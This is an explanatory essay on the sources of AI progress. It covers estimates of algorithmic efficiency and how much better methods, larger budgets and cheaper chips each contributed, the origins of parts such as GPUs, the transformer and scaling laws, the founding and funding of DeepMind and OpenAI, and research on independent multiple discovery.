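One way to measure improvements in methods is to track how much compute it takes to reach a fixed result. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) does this for AlexNet's performance at recognizing images. By 2019, developers could match it with one forty-fourth of the original compute.

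Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that the answer depends heavily on which result one picks as the target. The old methods could have reached an easy target with a little more compute, so the new methods seem to add little. For a hard target, the old methods might have needed an impractical amount of compute, and the new ones get almost all the credit. Hernandez and Brown thought their 44-fold estimate might strongly understate progress, because it is based on a result AlexNet could already achieve.

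*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted a statistical model to results from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year. This central estimate became the standard one, although a later calculation with updated data gave it a 95% confidence interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

Epoch AI attributes the wide intervals in this field mainly to a shortage of good data. Researchers often don't know how much compute was used to train a model, and most tests soon become too easy to show long-run trends. Compute and the quality of methods have also usually increased together, which makes it hard to estimate statistically how much each contributed. Wright's law and Moore's law are hard to tell apart for the same reason. The 2024 estimate also assumed that all developers had equally good methods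 at any given time, which is false.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to get around the problem by looking at families of models that a developer had trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute. They first used 1,324 scores from 38 tests to put 179 models on one scale of capability. They then assumed that

$$\text{capability} = k \ln C + b$$

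Here *k* measures how much capability rises with compute when the methods stay the same, and *b* measures the quality of the methods. Three families of Meta's LLaMA models gave an average *k* of 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same improvement from compute alone, a developer would have needed this many times more of it each year:

$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

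The result is very sensitive to *k*, which comes from only twelve models. Using the LLaMA 2 family alone would give a fourfold annual gain, and using the LLaMA 3.1 family alone would give a twentyfold one. Ho and colleagues could not explain why LLaMA 3.1 was so different, and their full range runs from no gain to a fiftyfold gain.

They also estimated the contribution of methods directly in units of capability. The frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year, and better methods would have raised it by about 0.3 with no increase in compute. By these estimates, methods account for slightly more than half of recent progress, but the range for the 0.3 is 0.1 to 0.5, so the share could be anywhere from about a fifth to about nine tenths.

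*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) brings together three figures that all imply that the compute requirement halves every six to eight months. One is a guess by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, so the agreement is weaker evidence than three separate measurements would be.

### Catching up is cheaper than going first

The highest estimates measure something different. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, estimated how quickly the training compute needed to copy a capability falls once somebody has reached it. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. For each of a dozen capability levels, he found the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them, and fitted a line through them.

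Scher averaged the lines using weights he chose himself, and the result implied that the compute requirement fell nearly 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. The median line implied a 16-fold fall each year. For the following year, he expected a fall of about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

The individual lines range from about twofold to about 30,000-fold a year, which a critic took as a sign that the method was unreliable. The critic also suspected that two models had driven the result, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher removed both, the average was 44-fold and the median was still 16-fold, and the critic withdrew that objection. Their views ended up fairly close, since both thought threefold was too low for catching up.

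Catching up is easier partly because a developer can train a small model on examples written by an existing large one. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97% of the large model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. The accounting attributes this saving to better methods, even though it was possible only because someone had already trained the large model. The timing of transformative AI depends more on progress at the frontier than on catching up, so Scher's figures are probably too high to use in the decomposition.

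### Two changes that needed scale

A threefold annual gain compounds to a roughly 59,000-fold improvement over a decade, and it is hard to account for all of it. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources by experiment. They started with a small, modern Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models. They then removed its improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed. Most of the improvements had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

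Together, all the tested changes since the LSTM, an older type of network, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying their separate savings would give 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Including published estimates for untested changes, such as better data, raised the total to about 76. But the 2024 estimate implied a 22,000-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023, nearly 300 times as much.

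Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain by training models of different sizes. To reach a low level of performance, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer. To reach a higher level, it needed 29 times as much, because Transformers make better use of additional compute. Extending these trends to the scale of 2023 models gave a factor of 352. Balancing model size and the amount of training text better added a factor of 3.7 at that scale.

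Including the smaller improvements, the total improvement was 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. Two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale, and both help developers with large budgets far more than those with small ones.

This makes *C* harder to separate from *A*. Suppose a developer keeps using one modern design and increases its training compute 4.1-fold a year, the historical trend for notable models. The developer's methods seem to get 63% more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM, but don't improve at all when compared with an ordinary Transformer. If we use the LSTM as the baseline, we therefore count the effect of higher spending as better methods.

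The buyer with AlexNet's budget can therefore afford little compute, and also gets little benefit from methods that work best with a lot of it.

The exact numbers are uncertain. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and Epoch AI criticized an extrapolation over about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues also admit that LSTMs might do better if they were tuned for as long as Transformers have been. *Algorithmic progress in language models* allowed for methods that work better at larger scale, and its fit suggested that the effect was negligible. But it relied on existing models, few of which were very large LSTMs, so its data could easily have missed the effect. An experiment, even a small one, that varies one thing at a time is better evidence on this point.

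### Better text

Some of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from better training text. Patel and Han combined model designs from different years between 2019 and 2025 with training text collections from different years. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7.

The 2019 collection contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025 developers could start with copies of much of the web and use another model to predict which pages would be most useful for training. People did this filtering specifically to train better language models, though the pages themselves were not made for that purpose.

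Patel and Han thought better designs were valuable mainly because they make large amounts of compute usable at all, since very large models otherwise tend to break down during training or run out of memory. A test at one small, fixed amount of compute can't measure that benefit. They also suspected that careful filtering of text matters less for large models because they can learn from almost anything. They found that text and designs together gave a 1.57-fold gain per year, well below the usual estimates.

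### Putting the factors together

The table shows each factor's share of the growth in effective compute. It combines annual growth of 3.5-fold in spending and 1.49-fold in price-performance with different estimates of how fast methods improved. The shares are rough because the estimates cover different periods and do not all measure quite the same thing.

| Source for better methods | Gain a year | Better methods | Larger budgets | Cheaper chips |
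|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 31% | 52% | 17% |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3-fold | 40% | 46% | 15% |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 52% | 36% | 12% |
| Epoch AI (best guess of one researcher) | 10-fold | 58% | 32% | 10% |
| Scher (catching up) | 20-fold | 64% | 27% | 9% |

Nobody knows whether methods or budgets contributed more. Cheaper chips have the smallest share in every row, between 9% and 17%. If Gundlach and colleagues are right about scale, some of the credit in the "better methods" column belongs to budgets, because developers got the full benefit of those methods only by paying for larger models.

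All the rows leave out the computing that a model does after training. Since September 2024, developers have released reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The best score on Epoch AI's index of capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Training a model to reason is a better method, but users also pay for much more computing for each question, which a full account would add to the budget.

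### What AI researchers think

Another approach is to ask AI researchers. For AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), 738 researchers who had published at two major machine learning conferences answered at least some of the questions, a response rate of 17%. Some of them estimated how much less progress there would have been if one input to AI had been smaller over the past decade. Each person got a random selection of questions, so fewer than 738 answered each one.

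| Imagined change | Median estimate of lost progress |
|---|---|
| Half as much researcher effort | 25% |
| Half as much funding | 35% |
| Half as much work on training data | 50% |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% |
| Computing costs fall 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 60% |

Cheaper hardware is the most important input in these answers but not in the decomposition. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the questions describe changes of different sizes. If funding is halved, a lab with $20 million has $10 million and can buy half as much computing. If computing costs fall 5-fold instead of 20-fold, a lab that still has $20 million can buy only a quarter as much.

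A quarter is two halvings. The median researcher thought that 40% of the progress would remain after both. If each halving cuts progress by the same proportion, each leaves the square root of 0.40, or 63%. That is a loss of 37% per halving, almost the same as the 35% for half as much funding. On this reading, researchers thought that a lab loses about as much from a smaller budget as from more expensive chips. The calculation is rough because funding also pays for people.

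Researchers thought AI would have made half as much progress if insights had come half as often, but three-quarters as much if half as many people had been working on it. They presumably thought the remaining people would still have had most of the important ideas, either because teams duplicate each other's work or because someone else would have had the same idea a little later.

These are opinions about a hypothetical history that few respondents would have had reason to think about before. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) used nearly identical questions and had 2,778 respondents, but its summary of results gives no medians for these inputs.

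The five medians add up to 220%. The total can exceed 100% because, if progress needs money, chips, data and ideas all at once, removing any one of them can eliminate most of that progress.

### Did cheap chips make the budgets possible?

The same problem affects the decomposition. Without the fall in chip prices after 2012, GPT-4's budget would have bought 96% less compute. Without the growth in budgets, 2023 chips would have delivered over 99.9999% less compute. These percentages can't be shares of one total, because they add up to more than 100%. The shares in the table divide up growth but don't measure how much AI progress each factor caused.

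A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* made this a general objection to such calculations. The commenter argued that if the price of computing had never fallen, most of the new methods would not exist, however talented the researchers, because people find methods by trial and error and each trial costs money. With expensive computing, researchers would have run fewer experiments and spent more time on small tricks of no lasting value.

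The growth in budgets also depended on cheaper chips. In 2012 a few researchers could afford to train AlexNet because game players had already paid for the development of fast, cheap GPUs. Its success gave companies a reason to fund larger models, and each later success justified a bigger budget. Without evidence that the idea worked, no sensible company would have started by spending a million times what AlexNet cost.

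If chip prices had stayed at their 2012 level while spending grew exactly as it did, developers would have had 23 times less compute in 2023. Compute was growing fivefold a year, so they would have been only about two years behind. But spending would have grown more slowly, because each experiment would have been more expensive and less impressive. Two years is therefore closer to a minimum for the delay than to a best guess.

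Starting in 2012 also makes budgets look more important, because it leaves out earlier improvements in price-performance. If price-performance doubled every two years from 1970 to 2012, a dollar bought about two million times as much computing in 2012 as in 1970. Larger budgets increased computing by about the same factor between AlexNet and GPT-4.

Kurzweil can therefore fairly claim that cheap general-purpose hardware came first and that the rest could not have happened without it, but the hardware alone was not enough. AI developers also increased their spending on a single computation a million-fold in ten years, and they had to do so before anyone could be sure that the larger models would be worth the money. Weather forecasters and film studios could buy the same chips but did not increase their spending that much.

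## What were the makers of today's AI trying to build?

Most of the people who made the parts of today's language models were not trying to build general AI. They were selling graphics cards to gamers, studying how people learn, or trying to translate English into German. The table sorts the main parts by what their makers wanted.

| Part | Who and when | What they wanted | Kind of purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
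| Backpropagation (a way to train networks) | David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, 1986, after earlier inventors | To explain how a network could learn | General science |
| Graphics chips | Nvidia and its rivals, 1990s | Better-looking computer games | Commercial product |
| CUDA (software for using those chips for other work) | Nvidia, 2007 | To sell the chips to scientists and engineers | Commercial product |
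| Web text | Web users since the 1990s; Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies web pages, since 2008 | To inform, sell and argue; Common Crawl wanted anyone to be able to study the web | Commercial product and general science |
| ImageNet (labeled photographs) | Fei-Fei Li and colleagues at Princeton, 2009 | Programs that recognize objects | Narrow AI |
| AlexNet | Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton in Toronto, 2012 | More accurate image recognition | Narrow AI |
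| Word embeddings (words as lists of numbers) | Yoshua Bengio and colleagues in Montreal, 2003; Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google, 2013 | Better language software | Narrow AI |
| Transformer | Eight researchers, mostly at Google, 2017 | Better and faster machine translation | Narrow AI |
| Generative pretraining | Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI, 2018 | One model for many language tasks | Stated pursuit of AGI |
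| Scaling laws | Jared Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, 2020 | To predict what a larger model would gain | Stated pursuit of AGI |
| Reasoning trained by reinforcement learning | OpenAI, 2024; the Chinese company DeepSeek, 2025 | Models that solve harder problems | Stated pursuit of AGI |

### Parts from other people's projects

A neural network learns by changing its numbers so that its error, *L*, gets smaller. For each number *w*, the training program has to know how much the error would change if *w* changed slightly. It then takes a small step in the direction that helps:

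$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here η sets the size of the step. Backpropagation starts from the error and works back through the network layer by layer, which gives all the slopes with about as much computation as a few runs of the network. Finding each slope separately, by nudging one number and running the network again, would have taken 60 million runs for a single step of AlexNet, which had 60 million numbers. A Finnish student, Seppo Linnainmaa, published the underlying method in 1970, in a thesis on how rounding errors build up in a calculation. Rumelhart, who helped make it famous in 1986, was a psychologist who wanted to model the mind.

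Before CUDA, a scientist who wanted to use a graphics chip had to recast her problem as a graphics task, for instance by storing her numbers as the colors of pixels. CUDA let her write something close to an ordinary program. Nvidia hoped for customers in fields like oil exploration and finance. Krizhevsky used CUDA to train AlexNet on two graphics cards in his bedroom at his parents' house, according to R&D World's *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga* (2026).

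ImageNet is the best example of Kurzweil's intersecting revolutions. Li's team took its categories from WordNet, a dictionary-like database that the psychologist George Miller had started in the 1980s to study how people organize words. The photographs came from the web, where people had posted them for their own reasons. The team paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to check millions of labels. Of all these people, only Li's team was trying to teach computers to see. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, AlexNet's five best guesses did not include the right answer for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

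Companies noticed at once. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reported that the Chinese search company Baidu offered Hinton and his two students $12 million. Hinton turned it down and organized an auction. DeepMind, which wanted to build AGI, soon dropped out as the price rose, and Google won with a bid of $44 million.

Google's researchers then produced the transformer while working on translation. To translate "bank" into French, a program has to know whether the sentence is about money or a river. A transformer gives every other word in the sentence a weight and mixes in information from each according to its weight. If *q* is a list of numbers for what word *i* is looking for, *k* one for what word *j* offers, and *d* the length of these lists, the weight is

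$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{\,q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}$$

When a transformer processes the word "bank" in a sentence about interest rates, it would give "rates" a high weight. The older LSTM networks read one word after another, which left most of a graphics chip idle. A transformer can process all the words of a training text at once, and graphics chips are well suited to such parallel work.

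Unlike the others in the table, the researchers in the last three rows worked for companies that said they wanted AGI. For the first GPT model, Radford's team trained a transformer to predict the next word in about 7,000 unpublished books, then trained it a little more on each test task. On nine of twelve tasks, it beat the best existing systems, most of which had been designed specifically for the task. But the team's paper is about language understanding, and they don't describe the work as a step toward AGI. Google researchers had also published an early form of pretraining in 2015. So an employer's aim doesn't always show the purpose of a particular piece of work. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)* that he didn't think AlphaFold, the company's program for predicting protein shapes, was likely to be on the path to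 AGI.

Scaling laws are a better case of work that mattered mainly to people with a very large model in mind. Kaplan's team measured how a language model's error at predicting text falls as training compute *C* rises, if the developer also balances the size of the model and the amount of text:

$$L \propto C^{-0.05}$$

Ten times the compute lowers the error by only about 11%, and halving the error takes roughly a million times as much compute. But the curve was smooth across many orders of magnitude, so a company could estimate how much a huge training run would lower the error before paying for it. Researchers at Baidu, another company that sold products, had already published similar curves for translation, speech and images in 2017.

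To train a model to reason, developers give it problems with answers that a program can check, mostly in mathematics and coding. The model writes out long attempts, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever led to correct answers. With this method alone, DeepSeek raised an experimental model's score on a contest for American high school students from 15.6% to 71.0%. The method is a form of reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error from rewards, which is much older than the companies now using it. Much of it comes from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who drew on theories of how animals learn.

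### The Bitter Lesson

Sutton (2019) argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that across 70 years of AI research, general methods that can use ever more computation have beaten methods that rely on human knowledge of a problem. Researchers like to build in their own knowledge, he wrote, which always helps at first but later stops helping or even gets in the way. Cheaper computers then let a simpler method overtake theirs.

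Chess was one of his examples. Most researchers in computer chess wanted programs that understood the game as people do, but the machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on a massive search through possible moves. The same thing happened in Go about twenty years later. In the 1970s, statistical methods won a speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency, against programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers abandoned their hand-designed descriptions of edges and shapes once neural networks worked.

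Kurzweil's argument depends on something close to this. Sutton attributes the pattern ultimately to the exponentially falling cost of computation, and he wrote that "the only thing that matters in the long run is the leveraging of computation". If he is right, researchers may spend ten years on a clever theory of mind that faster computers then make unnecessary. Goertzel and Yudkowsky both hoped that understanding intelligence would let people build AI early. Sutton thought that the contents of minds were hopelessly complex and that people should stop looking for simple ways to think about them.

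But somebody still has to supply the general method. Sutton wrote that in speech and games the researchers' effort looked wasted when massive computation became available "and a means was found to put it to good use". Kurzweil's curve leaves out the work of finding that means. Search and learning are both results of research, and Sutton spent his career on learning. His essay also advises researchers on which methods to work on, which would have little point if their choices made no difference.

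Sutton's own examples involve a lot of deliberate effort. IBM built special chips to beat Kasparov. DeepMind beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, when, according to Metz and colleagues, most researchers had expected that to take another ten years. Those researchers could see how fast computers were improving as well as DeepMind could. Sutton also treats more computation as something that becomes available by itself if you wait a little longer than a typical project lasts, but most of the extra compute between AlexNet and GPT-4 came from larger budgets.

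People now cite Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" whenever a bigger model does well. In February 2025, for example, *Rich Sutton's bitter lesson of AI* (Cook, 2025) mentioned an article that called xAI's Grok 3 another win for the lesson.

Sutton is less sure that language models are an example. When Patel interviewed him in September 2025, he agreed that they use massive computation, but said that training them on text written by people also puts in a great deal of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them eventually. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, replied that pretraining on human text is a crude but practical substitute for evolution, which gives animals a head start on learning. If Sutton is right, the largest investment in the history of AI has gone into the kind of shortcut he warned about. The success of reasoning models could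 support either man, since they learn by trial and error, but only after pretraining on much of the internet.

### The Hardware Lottery

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, gave a different explanation for why some methods win. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), she argued that a research idea can succeed because it suits existing hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Neural networks were her main example. Researchers had the essential ideas by the end of the 1980s, but the processors of the time did calculations one at a time, so neural networks became practical only with chips designed for video games.

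Two experiments suggest how much the type of chip mattered. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a large network that learned, among other things, to detect cats in images from YouTube. A year later a group at Stanford trained a network of about the same size on three machines with graphics chips.

Hooker's argument supports Kurzweil's view even more strongly than the Bitter Lesson does, because chip designers who weren't thinking about AI did some of the most important work in the field. It also helps explain why the AGI specialists surveyed in 2009 didn't favor neural networks. They had little reason to know that the chips in game consoles and gaming computers would suit that method so well.

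Kurzweil's curve counts all calculations alike. Google's 16,000 cores and the three machines at Stanford both add to the calculations per second that a dollar buys, but a forecaster who looked only at that number could not have told which would be more useful for neural networks. If gamers had wanted something other than fast graphics, the price of computing might have fallen just as quickly without giving AI researchers the kind of computing they needed. That element of luck makes the curve a poor basis for predicting a precise date.

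The lottery also matters less after 2012, because AI developers began to choose the hardware. By 2015, Google was running neural networks on chips it had designed, and Nvidia now designs its most expensive processors mainly for AI. Hooker worried that this specialization would make other approaches harder to try. Capsule networks, an alternative that Hinton proposed in 2017, ran badly on chips and software designed for the usual networks, so researchers had a practical reason to drop the idea regardless of its merit. Hooker argued in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) that the link between training compute and performance has become much less certain, and that companies rely too heavily on scale.

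### Legg reads Kurzweil

At least one of Kurzweil's readers took action, although Yudkowsky complained in 2002 that Kurzweil never told anyone to do anything. Legg told Patel that he formed his views on AGI around 2001, after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Around that time, Legg also worked for Goertzel at Webmind.

Legg concluded from the book that computing power and the world's data would grow exponentially for decades. He reasoned that algorithms able to use more computing and data would therefore become increasingly valuable, so people would look for them and probably find some. Better algorithms would in turn make computing and data more valuable and attract more investment. He thought that during the 2020s it should become possible to train a model on far more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and that big things would then start to happen. In a 2011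 blog post, his probability distribution for when human-level AI would arrive had a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025.

This is a better argument than Kurzweil's, and it has held up much better than the one about brain scans. It also explains how general progress and dedicated research could depend on each other. Researchers still have to discover the algorithm, but cheap computing increases the reward for finding it. Legg acted on that by starting a company.

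### A summit and a chessboard

In 2010, Legg, Mustafa Suleyman, and the neuroscientist Demis Hassabis were looking for money to build AGI. Hardly any investors were interested, but Yudkowsky's institute ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, that drew many of those who were. The investor Peter Thiel funded the conference, according to the database LittleSis.

Hassabis spoke there that year, and DeepMind's *The Podcast* (2019) lists his talk as "A systems neuroscience approach to building AGI". According to millicosm's *Book Review*, which retells the story from Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 book *The Infinity Machine*, Legg had brought Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. Mallaby talked with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s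 Demis Hassabis*. The account therefore relies on what one participant remembers, but Metz and colleagues, who interviewed more than 80 people, also reported that Yudkowsky made the introduction to Thiel.

Hassabis met Thiel at a party at Thiel's house in San Francisco. He had prepared for a year and decided to talk about chess. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023) reports that he told Thiel the best players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, even though the two pieces have the same value. Thiel invited the founders back the next day and soon agreed to invest £1.4 million (about $2.25 million at the time). Hassabis later said Thiel had never invested outside the United States before.

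This early investment was tiny by later standards. *Book review*, a LessWrong review of Mallaby's book, reports that Thiel liked DeepMind partly because almost nobody else would have backed it, and that by late 2012 he declined to invest more because it had become too expensive and too mainstream. Musk also invested, after Hassabis pointed out that superintelligent machines could follow people to Mars. R&D World lists Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as another early investor, but Tallinn wrote in a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* that he had missed the first round and ended up with about 1% of the company.

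DeepMind's first well-known system learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen and the score. Larry Page, then the head of Google, saw a demonstration, and Google bought the company in 2014, for $650 million according to Metz and colleagues. The founders turned down a bigger payout from Facebook, which would not agree to their conditions: no military use of the technology, and an independent board to oversee any AGI. From then on, Google's search advertising paid for much of the world's most prominent AGI research.

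Hassabis still uses the vocabulary of the Summit. He predicts that in ten years people will realize that today they "were standing in the foothills of the singularity" (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026).

### OpenAI

Musk disliked DeepMind's sale to Google. At his birthday party in July 2015 he quarreled with Page, who thought people would eventually merge with intelligent machines and that the best kind of intelligence should win. A few weeks later Musk had dinner with Sam Altman, who was running a startup incubator, and several AI researchers. They founded OpenAI that December.

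In its founding announcement, OpenAI discussed human-level AI and said it aimed to benefit humanity without having to make money for investors. Its 2018 charter made AGI the explicit goal and defined it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". By then OpenAI needed far more money than its donors were providing. In 2019 it set up a for-profit company and took $1 billion from Microsoft.

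In a February 2023 Twitter post, reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023), Altman wrote of Yudkowsky that "eliezer has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else." He added that Yudkowsky had got many of them interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when the idea was far outside respectable opinion, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

What Altman said about DeepMind fits the other accounts, and he was in a position to know about OpenAI. But "more than anyone else" is hard to take literally. The introduction Yudkowsky made at a conference helped, but other people wrote AlexNet and designed the chips. Altman was also teasing a man who had warned for years that AI could kill everyone. Yudkowsky did influence the future, as he had said individuals could. But he had wanted careful people to build a safe AI, and his warnings instead persuaded several ambitious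 people that AI was important enough to build quickly.

### Dedicated projects that led nowhere

The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI aimed at general AI, which had been the original goal of the whole field. Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a guide he has updated since, notes that all the ambitious early projects failed to reach it. Partly for that reason, most researchers moved to special-purpose systems in the 1970s and 1980s. Those who still wanted general AI eventually organized separately, with a workshop of about 40 people in 2006, a conference series from 2008 and a journal from 2009.

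Cyc is probably the purest test of the approach that Sutton criticized. Douglas Lenat started it in 1984 to give a computer common sense by writing down what everybody knows, in a formal language, one fact at a time. His team expected to need at least a million facts. They wrote many more than that over decades, but Cyc never became a general AI. Language models picked up much of the same knowledge from text written for people.

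Goertzel turned parts of Novamente into an open-source project called OpenCog in 2008. Its programs for logical reasoning, learning and deciding what to pay attention to were supposed to work on one shared store of knowledge, and Goertzel expected each to help when another got stuck. This is a reasonable idea, and OpenCog never had more than a tiny fraction of the money that went into language models, so its failure to produce AGI doesn't prove the design was wrong. But it also lacked a way to show investors steady improvement, because a system like this may show little progress until its parts work together. A language model's error, by contrast, falls predictably as the model gets larger.

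The Singularity Institute originally planned to build an AI. It started work on Flare, a programming language meant for an AI that would rewrite its own code, but soon abandoned the language and never built the AI. As Yudkowsky became more worried about what a badly designed AI would do, the institute turned to mathematical research on how to make one safe. The planned AI contributed nothing to current systems, but the institute's conference helped DeepMind find its first investor.

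Kurzweil's own attempt was more modest. He joined Google in 2012 to work on language, and his team there developed a more efficient version of Smart Reply, which suggests short answers to emails. They organized it as a hierarchy, in line with his theory of how the brain's cortex works. Google added it to Gmail in 2017. A few weeks later, others at Google published the transformer, which did not draw on his theory.

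### Putting the parts together

The parts of today's AI came largely from people with other purposes, but the groups that combined them and kept making the result larger mostly wanted AGI. OpenAI's first GPT had 117 million adjustable numbers in June 2018. Two years later, GPT-3 had 175 billion, about 1,500 times as many. Google had invented the transformer and had far more computers, but it used BERT, the successful language model it built in 2018, to improve its search results.

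Wanting to build AGI was not enough to lead companies to the right method. According to *Book review*, DeepMind put much of its effort into games, underestimated scaling laws around 2019 and fell behind for a while. OpenAI also spent its early years on video games and a robot hand. The goal seems to have changed how these companies reacted to a promising result. A team that wants better translation can stop when the translations are good, but OpenAI had a reason to ask what would happen if Radford's model were a thousand times larger, even though nobody could say what such a model would be for.

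Well-informed people in business doubted that language models would be useful for much. Bill Gates told Sam Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman over dinner that he would remain skeptical until a model could do something that took critical thinking, such as pass an advanced high school biology exam. By then Microsoft had put $3 billion into OpenAI. Five months later, in August 2022, Altman and Brockman came back with GPT-4, which got 59 of the exam's 60 multiple-choice questions right.

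The pattern is real, but less neat than it looks in the table. The table lists only parts used in successful systems, so it leaves out Cyc, OpenCog and everything else people built for AGI that nobody uses. It also classifies work by its stated purpose, and people can have several purposes. Hinton wanted to understand how the brain works as well as to recognize photographs. Sutskever, who worked on AlexNet as a student, co-founded OpenAI three years later.

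If the programmer in the 2002 chat had ignored Kurzweil and joined a project to build general AI, he would probably have spent years on software that did not lead to it. Working on graphics chips would have done more for AI, although he could not have known that. By 2018, joining a general AI project was the better advice, because the chips, the text and the transformer all existed, and a small team that wanted a general system could start combining them.

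## Would someone else have built it anyway?

A small team that started combining the chips, the text and the transformer in 2018 could truthfully say that it had caused what it built. How much sooner the thing existed because of that team is a separate question. To answer it, we compare the date on which a group got its result with the date on which the next group would have got there if the first had never existed:

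$$\text{effect on timing} = T_{\text{without}} - T_{\text{with}}$$

Suppose a drug company spends ten years on a malaria pill and starts selling it in March 2030. A university team has been working on the same compound and would have had a pill ready that July without the company. The company made every pill it sells, but its ten years of work brought the pill forward by only four months.

Nobody can observe when the work would have been finished without the company, so people tend to use the date on which the second group actually finished. This can understate or overstate the company's contribution. If the university team learned from the company's patents, it would have taken longer on its own. If it gave up in March because someone had beaten it, there is no second date, and the company looks irreplaceable.

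The answer also depends on how many groups we remove. Suppose ten laboratories each have a 5% chance a year of making some discovery, independently of each other. The average wait for the first success is then about

$$\frac{1}{10 \times 0.05} = 2 \text{ years}, \qquad \frac{1}{9 \times 0.05} \approx 2.2 \text{ years}, \qquad \frac{1}{1 \times 0.05} = 20 \text{ years}$$

with ten laboratories, nine and one. Closing any single laboratory costs less than three months, but closing nine of them costs 18 years. Kurzweil could therefore be right to tell a programmer that no single project matters much, even if dedicated research as a whole changes the date enormously.

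### Inventing the telephone twice

On February 14, 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers at the US patent office for nearly identical telephones. People would still have had telephones without Bell. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions and discoveries that several people had made independently around the same time. Kelly (2010) quotes their example of six men who each claimed to have applied electricity to the railroad. Ogburn and Thomas asked, given railroads and electric motors, "is not the electric railroad inevitable?" They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place.

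The sociologist Robert Merton went further and hypothesized that all scientific discoveries "are in principle multiples", including those that only one person seems to have made (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). One of his cases was Henry Cavendish, who left many discoveries unpublished, so other people had to make them again. This is about as close as anyone can come to seeing what would have happened without a particular scientist. Cavendish found in 1781 that electric current rises in proportion to voltage, but Georg Ohm didn't publish the same law until 1827.

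Merton was more careful about the word "inevitable" in a later paper, *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963). He pointed out that we usually know which scientists solved a problem but not how many others tried and failed, so nobody can say how many people must work on a problem to make a solution likely within a given period. If funders cut the number too far, he warned, the discovery might become "anything but inevitable", at least for a while. He also thought individuals affect when discoveries are made, because a scientific genius did the work of a considerable number of lesser scientists, who would eventually have made the same discoveries between them.

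A list of simultaneous discoveries can't show how common they are, because its compilers went looking for them. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects studies that start from all the work in a field. Structural biologists deposit protein models in a shared database before they publish, so researchers can see when two teams independently worked on the same protein. This happened for 2.9% of proteins. A 1966 survey of scientists implies a similar rate, about 2.5% per project.

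If somebody else has a chance *p* of publishing a given idea each year, the chance that nobody publishes it in 20 years is

$$(1-p)^{20}$$

With *p* at 2% to 3%, there is a 54% to 67% chance that if a scientist drops an idea of average quality, no one else will pick it up within two decades. Clancy's arithmetic relies on the rough assumptions that the risk stays constant and that a project takes a year.

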